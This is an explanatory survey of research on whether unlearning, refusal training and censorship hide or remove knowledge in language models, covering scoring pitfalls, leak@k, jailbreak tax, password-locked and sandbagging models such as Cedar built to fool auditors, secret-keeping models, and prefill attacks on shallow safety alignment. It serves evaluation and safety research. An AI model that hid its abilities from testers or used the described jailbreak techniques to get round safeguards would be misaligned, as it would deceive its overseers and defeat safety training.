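| Zephyr after RMU, cybersecurity questions after examples from law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 36% |
| Zephyr after RMU, biology questions translated into Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 27% |

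In the first case, the additional answers were about as accurate as those of the original model, which scored 46.6%. Unless the model answered mainly the easier questions, it had kept most of its knowledge but had nearly stopped answering. The recovery was real, although the 1,750% figure summarizes it poorly. In the last case, the translation doubled the overall score by getting the model to answer more questions, but it didn't bring back much knowledge, since the additional answers were hardly better than guesses. The remaining result lies between chance and the original model's 42.0%.

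Jang and colleagues used both ways of reading answers on the same models. They counted a reply as valid if its next token was exactly A, B, C or D. They gave invalid replies 25%, the expected score for guessing, so a model gained nothing just by answering more often. About 40% of the RMU model's replies were valid, against about 90% of the ELM model's. The RMU model's valid replies were right 39% of the time. When its reply was invalid, the most probable of the four letters was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the model showed no preference for the right letter in those cases.

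Jang and colleagues twice translated the questions into Hindi, which raised the RMU model's share of valid replies from 37% to just over 50%. The accuracy of those replies fell to between 31% and 34%, and the score based on probabilities stayed at or slightly below its initial 30%. They conclude that format explains many of the recoveries reported in earlier work. This fits the last row of the table well, but it doesn't explain the first row, which concerns a method they didn't test. It also doesn't explain the ELM result with Hindi filler, since that model reached 57% whether they scored its text or its probabilities.

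Comparing the letters' probabilities can also mislead. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested a version of Zephyr unlearned with NPO, which scored 26% by this rule. When they added a fifth option saying that the model didn't know the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. The original score had measured the model's preference among four letters that it rarely chose once it had the fifth option. An RMU model picked the wrong letter for one question but then gave part of the correct answer in its explanation.

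Testers can also compare the probabilities of each option's full text rather than its letter. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when the researchers compared letters, but not when they compared the text of the options. The paper warns that this choice between letters and text can also make tests with prompts inconclusive.

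The type of question also matters. In experiments on unlearning individual scientific claims, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found higher error rates on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing can't explain this order, because a guesser gets more multiple-choice questions wrong than true-or-false ones. Error rates also dropped sharply on questions that hadn't been used in the unlearning. A tester who switched from one set of questions to another could therefore see knowledge return without any special prompt. That would still be evidence of suppression, but if the tester had changed the prompt at the same time, they might wrongly credit the prompt.

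Free-form answers avoid the problem of letters, but they are harder to score. A common method scores a reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with a reference answer. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the reference answer was that an invented author mostly wrote historical fiction. A reply that repeated the sentence but ended in "fantasy" scored 0.8, although it got the only important fact wrong. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. Asked which language another invented author usually wrote in, an unlearned model correctly replied that she mainly wrote in English. The reply scored 0.20 because the reference answer was a longer sentence in different words.

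### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

A tester can ask the model to explain its answer, which helps to separate knowledge from luck. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher edited the activations of two Llama 3 models, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a variant of RMU, and many of their answers to WMDP biology questions changed from wrong to right. Only 40% of the RMU model's explanations supported these new answers, and 47% of the other model's did. The remaining explanations contradicted the answer, were incoherent or gave no reason for it.

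The fair baseline for these figures is about 60%, not 100%, because unlearned models may explain even their settled answers badly. When an answer had been right both before and after the edit, the explanation supported it in 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for the variant. The original Llama model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time, so the unlearning had probably damaged its ability to explain answers as well as to choose them. The samples were small, and the differences from the baseline are uncertain.

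Some of the shortfall is expected even if the recovery is real. If a model scores 54% on four-option questions by knowing some of the answers and guessing the rest, it knows about 39% of the answers and guesses another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. These should also be more common among answers that have just become right than among those that were right both times, because the model would have to guess correctly twice to get an answer into the second group. The same check would work for answers recovered by prompting, and would be most useful when the gain in accuracy is small.

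### Counting the best of many replies

Many tests use only the single most probable reply, and so miss suppressed answers that repeated sampling would bring out. Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced a measure called leak@k to capture them. It is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies to the same question:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$, from 0 to 1. If replies are simply right or wrong, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ replies is right. To estimate it, the researchers drew $n = 200$ replies per question. If $c$ of them were right, the estimate is

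$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ replies picked at random from the 200 include a right one. The measure is very sensitive when $k$ is large. If only two of the 200 replies are right, leak@128 for that question is 87%.

The researchers applied it to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using a Llama model with about a billion weights. They trained the model on 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. With the most random sampling they tried, the NPO model's score rose from 21% with one reply to 75% with 128, and the gradient difference model's score rose from 26% to 84%. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model truly forget.

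They also tested a model retrained without the 20 authors, and its score rose from 17% with one reply to 62% with 128. This model had never seen the facts, so it must have guessed them, or the scoring must have accepted wrong answers. NPO's lead over it was 4 points with one reply and 12 points with 128. This lead is some evidence that the NPO model retained information, but much weaker evidence than its 75% score would be alone. A variant of NPO scored 55% with 128 replies, less than the retrained model.

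On another benchmark, based on news articles, one question asked how many jobs a telephone company planned to cut. The retrained model hadn't seen the article, but at least one of its 128 replies gave the correct figure of 11,000. A round number of about the right size is easy to guess in 128 attempts.

The effect is strongest on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks one of four options at random each time has this chance of being right at least once in $k$ attempts:

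$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

A model guessing at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt, and a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, 90% in eight and 99% in 16. A tester who counted the best of 16 replies would therefore give a model that knew nothing an almost perfect score. A model that always gives the same letter gains nothing from further attempts. The NPO version of Zephyr stayed at about 26% on WMDP however many replies the researchers drew, which they attributed to overly aggressive unlearning that had disrupted its choice of answers.

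Scoring errors build up in the same way. Suppose another language model judges the replies and accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 incorrect replies is 72%.

A one-in-a-hundred chance that a conversation reveals a person's details may matter for privacy. But leak@k picks the best of the 128 replies by comparing each with the answer, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do that. A tester who wants to know what the weights contain can instead take the most common answer. On a four-option question, this is still right only 25% of the time if the model guesses at random. If the model chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, the most common answer over 100 draws is right about 99% of the time. If the model denied the Great Fire in 24 replies out of 25, the most common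 answer would miss the date unless the tester counted only the replies that gave one.

### When the prompt makes answers worse

Prompts can also hide knowledge by making a model less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked whether the answers that jailbreaks obtain are any good. This is difficult to judge for truly dangerous requests, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics and WMDP biology. They did this by fine-tuning the models or by giving them instructions to refuse. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and looked only at questions that the model had answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

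$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

The tax varied greatly and reached 92% in mathematics, where the worst losses came from the same kind of automated prompt-writer that Diamant and colleagues later dropped for leaking answers. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights normally solved 94% of the school mathematics problems, but under the worst jailbreak it solved only about 8% of those it attempted. The model still had the ability, since a simple instruction that cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce its accuracy, and many worked examples reduced it only slightly. A tester who saw only the worst result would wrongly conclude that the model could barely do arithmetic.

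The researchers also reworded harmless mathematics problems to be about crime or weapons, so that they would trigger a model's own safety training. Because strange wording might itself make a problem harder, they wrote versions about mythical creatures and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. Jailbreaks still reduced the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku by up to 26%.

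Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The jailbreaks also reduced accuracy less on factual recall than on reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require more reasoning.

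Most studies of unlearning use much smaller models, such as Zephyr-7B, so an elaborate prompt may fail because the model can't follow it. Jang and colleagues found that Hindi filler before an English question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57%, but translating the question itself into Hindi left it at about 29%. The translated questions may have failed because Zephyr reads Hindi poorly. Running them on the original model would help show whether it does.

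The original model's score under the same prompt is also a better ceiling for the recovery fraction. Suppose the original model scores 64% and the unlearned one 30%, and a prompt raises the unlearned model to 40%. The usual formula gives a recovery fraction of 10/34, or 29%. But if the same prompt lowers the original model to 45%, the unlearned model has regained 10 of the 15 points available with that prompt, or 67%.

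## Testing the test on models known to hide knowledge

Researchers can confirm in several ways that a model contains hidden knowledge, and then count how often prompts fail to recover it. They can hide an ability behind a password, then use the password to show that it is still there. They can teach a model a secret and check that the secret affects what it does. They can also study models that usually censor certain political facts but sometimes state them.

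### Abilities locked behind a password

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models' abilities behind a password. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. They had first trained the weaker model to at least attempt the task. Without the password, a coding model with about 7 billion weights wrote programs about as badly as a model with 1 billion.

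The researchers locked five abilities: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, answering MMLU questions, and a toy task of applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. They then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, but MMLU needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that this is because the single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to memorise and gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

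Unlocking also spread beyond the demonstrations. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock another with a different password. In the toy task, models that had learned the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but they still didn't need very much.

These experiments tested fine-tuning, not prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing jailbreaks, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks. A prompt might therefore open a lock only because the lock was weak.

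Hofstätter and others compared prompting directly with fine-tuning in a 2025 benchmark, The Elicitation Game. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both methods could bring out locked answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. One possible reason is that a prompt has to influence only one token to get the right letter, but has to keep the model out of its locked behaviour for hundreds of tokens to get a program.

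The same benchmark included a harder lock, called circuit breaking, which adds training that disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. Le and colleagues built a model with this lock, and its accuracy with the password stayed within four points of the original model's. Without the password, even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy, compared with 90% to 103% on eleven models with ordinary password locks.

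Fine-tuning does not always recover more than prompting. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested the models that Hofstätter and others had released. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, prefill and five worked examples each gave accuracies between 50% and 58%. Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations reached only 18% to 39%, and varied widely from run to run. Too little training is a likely explanation, because the demonstrations were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and Greenblatt's team had needed hundreds of demonstrations of that kind.

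On the circuit-broken base model, which had no chat training, prefill reached 61% and worked examples reached 27%. On the circuit-broken chat model, prefill reached 25% and worked examples reached 28%. A tester who had tried only worked examples would have missed most of what the base model could do.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested unmodified models instructed to answer wrongly. These models certainly still have the knowledge, because nobody has changed their weights. Under these instructions, Qwen3-32B scored 27% on MMLU, which rose to 68% with prefill and 73% with worked examples. The same techniques did little for Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 17% to 28% with prefill and 20% with worked examples. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised its score to 74%. A few demonstrations can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so Llama must have known most of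 them already. Prefill had produced only about a fifth of the gain that fine-tuning did. For Mistral-24B, worked examples lowered the score from 24% to 16%.

### Auditors against an opponent

The people who locked these models did not try very hard to defeat prompts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with models whose makers tried harder. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could, and the blue team had to identify those two.

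One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated one with 8 billion unless it was given a password. The red team trained it to match the probabilities the smaller model gave to every possible next token, not only the tokens it chose, so Cedar made the mistakes of a real, weaker model. It underperformed on tests including reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges.

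In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading the models' answers and on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. The team expected sandbagging models to improve more than honest ones, but Cedar improved less than the unmodified small Llama used for comparison. The team classified one model out of five correctly, and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

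The only correct verdict was on Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by eight points with prompting. The true gap was 13 points, so prompts had recovered much of the hidden ability. But honest models also improved with prompts, sometimes by more, and different models responded to different prompts. Taylor and colleagues report that the team never found a principled way to tell which improvements indicated hidden ability.

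In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. After training on one correct transcript from a test, Cedar performed better on that test than it did with its password, and the team identified it. The researchers later found that the same procedure would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, almost three times the true gap, so some of that gain must have been real improvement rather than hidden ability. One honest model gained ten points on the science questions, and the team wrongly kept it under suspicion.

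This single contest used two sandbagging models made from the same Llama model, so it can't provide a general miss rate for prompts. The red team also knew roughly which methods to expect, and the rules allowed it to train against those that use only inputs and outputs. Still, the contest shows that prompts can fail across many tasks on a model with a large hidden ability. In a practice round, the red team had made sandbagging models by training them on the behaviour of a model told to underperform. Those were easier to catch because they sometimes made mistakes that looked deliberate.

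### Secrets that a model uses but denies

A locked ability differs from a fact that a model knows but won't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used three designs to train models to keep a specific secret.

The Taboo model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in its prompt or in the 300 conversations that introduce the secret, so the model has to infer it from hints during training.

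The User Gender model was trained on 500 questions that people had asked about themselves, with answers that made sense only if every user was a woman or, in another version, a man. If a user asks how much iron they need, for example, the model gives the figure for the sex it was trained to assume. If a user asks what gender the model thinks they are, it replies that it can't tell.

The Secret Side Constraint model receives an ordinary request along with an instruction, such as to answer as a telegram, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode it. The secret is in the prompt, and the weights supply only the ability to read it, which the original Llama model already had to some extent. Getting the model to decode the instruction therefore shows that prompts can overcome a refusal, but not that they can retrieve a fact stored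 in the weights.

Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models had learned them, since a failed extraction might otherwise have meant only that the model had not learned its secret. They asked the Taboo model to hint at any word, and had GPT-4 judge how clearly the hints pointed to the secret word. They gave the User Gender model 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for women and the other for men. They also tested whether the third model obeyed encoded instructions that it had not seen in training. All three did far better than the original models, and about as well as original models given the secret in plain text in the prompt.

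To measure success, Cywiński and colleagues gave the model's replies to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the encoded instruction, where GPT-4 scored the closest guess for similarity to the real instruction. The table shows the average results. "Many examples" means a long series of exchanges in which an assistant reveals other secrets, and "speaking as the user" means having the model write the user's side of the conversation.

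| Technique | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Many examples | 1.5% | 18.0% | 56.1% |
| Prefill | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Speaking as the user | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

Since there are only two options for gender, guessing gives 50%. If we assume that a reply either reveals the gender or tells the guesser nothing, the share of replies that reveal it, $s$, follows from the accuracy:

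$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Direct questions then revealed the gender about 1% of the time, prompts with many examples 12%, prefilling 91%, and speaking as the user 95%. A tester who used only the first two methods would usually have missed a secret that either of the others revealed more than 90% of the time.

Small differences in wording also mattered. The researchers tried ten prefills on the User Gender model, each the start of a reply that would go on to state the user's gender. On separate validation questions, accuracy ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the prefill. They used the best one in the main experiment, so the 95.5% in the table comes from a prefill selected from ten. Someone who had tried only one reasonable prefill might have concluded that prefill doesn't work on this model.

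The secret word was much harder to extract, even though the model showed in every game that it knew the word. With a prefill, the model rarely refused but tended to give a wrong word, such as "secret". Success rose sharply when Cywiński and colleagues combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language. They suggest that training suppressed the English token but left the concept and its translations intact.

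Playing the game was easier and revealed the word far more often than any of the attacks in the table. The small guessing model identified the word 42% of the time from an ordinary request for a hint and the reply to it. None of those replies contained the word, so a tester who searched only for the word would have counted them all as failures.

### Facts that censored models withhold

All of these secrets were artificial. Casademunt and colleagues instead studied Chinese models whose own developers had censored them, but not as a test. However, nobody knows exactly which facts these models contain.

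To build a test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, using 10 to tune their techniques and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false statement scored less, so this selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it refused to answer.

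The correct facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers split its answers into separate facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. More than 1,500 facts met both conditions. Gemini then read the censored models' replies and recorded whether they stated, contradicted or omitted each fact.

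The results below pool ten replies to each question, and the majority decides whether a fact counts as stated or contradicted. The last three techniques change the model's weights or activations.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
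| System prompt | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefill | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Speaking as the user | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| 16 worked examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| No chat format | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Weights edited to prevent refusals | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steered activations | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

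On the larger model, the best prompts did as well as any change to the weights or activations. On the smaller one, ordinary questions revealed 26% of the facts, the best prompt-only technique 61%, and honesty fine-tuning 73%. The fine-tuning data encouraged honesty in general and didn't cover the censored subjects.

The best prompt-only technique on the smaller model was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document in which an uncensored AI system answers the question. A single reply obtained this way stated 29% of the facts on average, less than half of what ten replies revealed together. With only one reply per question, worked examples would have done better, at 34%.

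The researchers then tried the two strongest prompt-only techniques on three much larger models. The table gives the share of facts stated across ten replies.

| Model | Ordinary questions | No chat format | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini, the source of the facts, scored 97.8% by the same measure, so DeepSeek-R1 came close to the practical maximum.

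Casademunt and colleagues argue that these facts must come from the models themselves. Apart from the questions, neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning data dealt with the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the models the answers. The models also hadn't picked up the facts from a Western model's writing, because examples written by the censored models generally worked better.

This argument rules out teaching but not guessing, which probably accounts for a few of the recovered facts but not most of them. A model continuing a document about censorship might guess that the uncensored answer criticizes the government, and some of the facts are general enough to get right that way. Dropping the chat format also made replies longer, and longer replies contain more guesses. But if guessing explained most of the gain, the models should also have made more false claims. Instead, the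 share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 contradicted fell from 25% to 2% without the chat format.

Having the model speak as the user was the best technique on the artificial secrets but the worst one here. It made both Qwen3 models less honest than ordinary questions did. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, while the larger one finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply to it.

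No technique eliminated falsehoods. Without the chat format, 17% of the larger model's replies still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 4% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Prefill raised the share of the smaller model's replies containing a falsehood from 45% to 48%. This model always reasons before it answers, which makes it hard to set the opening words of the answer itself.

Worked examples made the model more honest, but apparently not by showing it how to be honest, since answers to random, unrelated chat questions also improved honesty considerably. The researchers attribute most of the effect to filling the context with earlier conversation. Censorship training may have focused mainly on the first question in a conversation. Sixteen examples worked best, and adding more reduced the effect.

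The models could also recognise falsehoods they had written. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its earlier answers as if another system had produced them, and asked whether they were accurate. The smaller model flagged 96% of its untruthful answers, but also 29% of its truthful ones. A model might detect some falsehoods from their official tone, without knowing the facts. Still, the test needs only a prompt, and it found signs of knowledge in a model that stated only about a quarter of the facts when asked directly. The framing of the question made a large difference. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model to admit to mistakes in its own last answer, it did worse than chance.

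### How much a prompt search misses

Calculating the share of hidden knowledge that a prompt misses requires knowing how much the model has. Researchers can establish this with a password or by checking that the model uses its secret. For the censored models, they can only establish a minimum. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty fine-tuning brought out 73 facts in every 100 and the best prompt brought out 61, so the prompt missed at least 12 of the 73, or about one in six. The system prompt missed at least 46 of the 73, or almost two thirds. The true shares are higher if the weights also contain facts that fine-tuning didn't bring out.

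A technique's success can vary widely with the secret and the model. Speaking as the user failed to reveal the user's gender about 5% of the time and the secret word 93% of the time. Prompting with many examples failed on all of the artificial secrets but was the best technique on Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It therefore makes little sense to assign a technique a fixed sensitivity, like the 60% assumed in the earlier Bayesian example, and apply it to a new model.

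Trying several techniques helps because they fail on different models. A tester who used both prefill and worked examples would have recovered a large part of what was hidden in the User Gender model, the password-locked Mistral models and the larger censored models. The same tester would have missed the secret word and would probably have concluded that Cedar was hiding nothing. In both cases, training had blocked what the tester was looking for, which was the word itself in the secret-word model and signs of greater ability in Cedar.

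These figures also depend on how well the tester chose the prompts. Both studies of secrets tuned their prompts on the same model they tested, using separate questions. This avoids inflating the score but requires knowing the answers to those questions. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't tell which of ten prefills is best, and has to use them all or risk picking one of the worst.

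### Artificial secrets and natural ones

Artificial secrets are probably easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually add them with a short round of fine-tuning at the end of training, which may change a model only superficially. The finding that toy models were harder to unlock when they had learned their lock from the start supports this. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a locked model has recently been trained in the ability it hides, so that ability may be easier to draw out than a naturally hidden one. Cywiński and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might represent a secret in a more distributed way if the secret emerged over many stages of training.

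But artificial secrets can also be harder to find. The red team designed Cedar to defeat auditors, and the Taboo training suppressed a single English word more thoroughly than a developer could easily suppress a whole subject. A commercial developer built the censorship into DeepSeek-R1, and sixteen unrelated questions and answers undid most of it. Taylor and colleagues also note that a model that decides for itself to underperform may need to reason about when and how to do so, and its written reasoning could give it away. Cedar didn't need to reason about this because it had been trained when and how to underperform.

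The natural test has its own bias: the researchers relied on Qwen3 sometimes stating the facts, so they were studying censorship that was already incomplete. Even after honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model contradicted or failed to mention 27% of the facts, and nobody can yet say how many of those it knows.

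## Refusal training and RLHF: what prompts show about them

Developers use refusal training to change how a model responds to requests for dangerous information, not to erase the information. If they erased all of it, the model would have trouble recognising some dangerous requests, such as one for help in making a nerve agent. When a prompt gets a refusing model to answer correctly, the tester has shown that the model still has information that refusal training was not meant to remove. This leaves open how far the training changed the model's disposition, meaning its tendency to respond in certain ways across different situations.

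A model's disposition to refuse can be narrow, applying only when a request arrives in plain words at the start of a conversation, or broad, applying to any wording of the request and even when half of a helpful answer has already been written. Each prompt tests one situation, so a varied set of prompts can show how broad the disposition is, regardless of what it shows about the model's knowledge.

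### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. They gave both kinds of model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the chat version to none. The chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

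The researchers then began the base model's answers with one of five refusal openings and let it continue. Its rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that begins by declining a request usually goes on declining it. A developer could therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal its most probable opening.

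To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much the chat and base models disagreed at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same prediction. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a helpful answer and one that begins a refusal. If the base model gives them 80% and 20%, and the chat model 1% and 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 bits. If the two models make the same predictions once a helpful answer has begun, the divergence at every later position in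 that answer is zero.

The real models came fairly close to this pattern. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they explain its consequences by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

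The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first probability and leaving the second unchanged. A tester who uses prefill supplies the opening of the answer, so the result depends only on how training affected the rest.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its response was prefilled with the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when it was prefilled with 40. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the next generation of the family, had the same weakness. *SafeThinker* (2026), by Fang, Luo and colleagues, reports that it gave harmful answers in 81.5% of tests with ten prefilled tokens and 68.5% with 40, but for only 4.2% of a separate set of direct requests for prohibited content.

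Part of the divergence at the start of a reply probably arises because post-training also teaches a model to open its replies like an assistant. Later tokens are usually easier for both models to predict, which leaves less room for divergence. The prefill tests avoid these problems. Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time even after 40 tokens of one, so the safety training did reach past the opening to some extent.

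These tests also measure a model's willingness to answer better than its knowledge. The judge checked answers for harmfulness but not correctness. Giving the model the first forty tokens of a harmful answer may also supply some of the content.

### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of safety training is concentrated at the start of an answer. First, people who write example answers for fine-tuning do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, the reward in reinforcement learning depends on answers the model produces. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful openings rarely occur in training, which leaves little opportunity to correct what follows them.

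Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue a text in the direction it has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. Given the first few words of a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the remaining words changes it little.

A model gives every possible token a score before it computes probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A first word with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if later tokens are nearly certain and training takes small enough steps, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later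 predictions close to the base model's.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, two base Llama models gave the next token an average probability that rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. By the formula above, a token with that probability still gets a push of 0.5. So the theory explains why training favours the opening, but does not show that training must leave the rest of the answer almost untouched.

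If the cause is a tendency to continue in the same direction, the model is also vulnerable after the start of its answer. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, placing harmful text either at the start of its answer or partway through a refusal. The table gives the share of the resulting answers that were harmful. Each range covers harmful text of 25 to 100 tokens.

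| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals that follow harmful text at various points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Even a refusal many tokens long gave the ordinary model almost no protection once harmful text followed it. Training on harmful starts helped in both tests, but much less when the harmful text came later. A tester who tried only prefill would have rated the last two models about equally, even though one was several times more likely to fail when the harmful text came in the middle.

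### Spreading refusal through the answer

The training on harmful starts follows a method introduced by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. Afterwards, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, and a prefill of 40 tokens produced a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. When Fang and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its failure rate under prefill fell to 0.6%.

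The training broadened the model's tendency to refuse, giving partial but uneven protection against attacks it had not included. After the training, an automated search for prompts succeeded on 18.4% of the 330 harmful instructions, down from 36.5%. Sampling replies under many different settings succeeded on 11.3%, down from 54.9%.

The training is unlikely to have also removed much knowledge. It rewards the model for returning to a refusal, which the model can do without losing any facts about the subject. A few hundred examples also cover very little of what the model knows about dangerous subjects. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the broadened model comply, which suggests that it had kept the ability.

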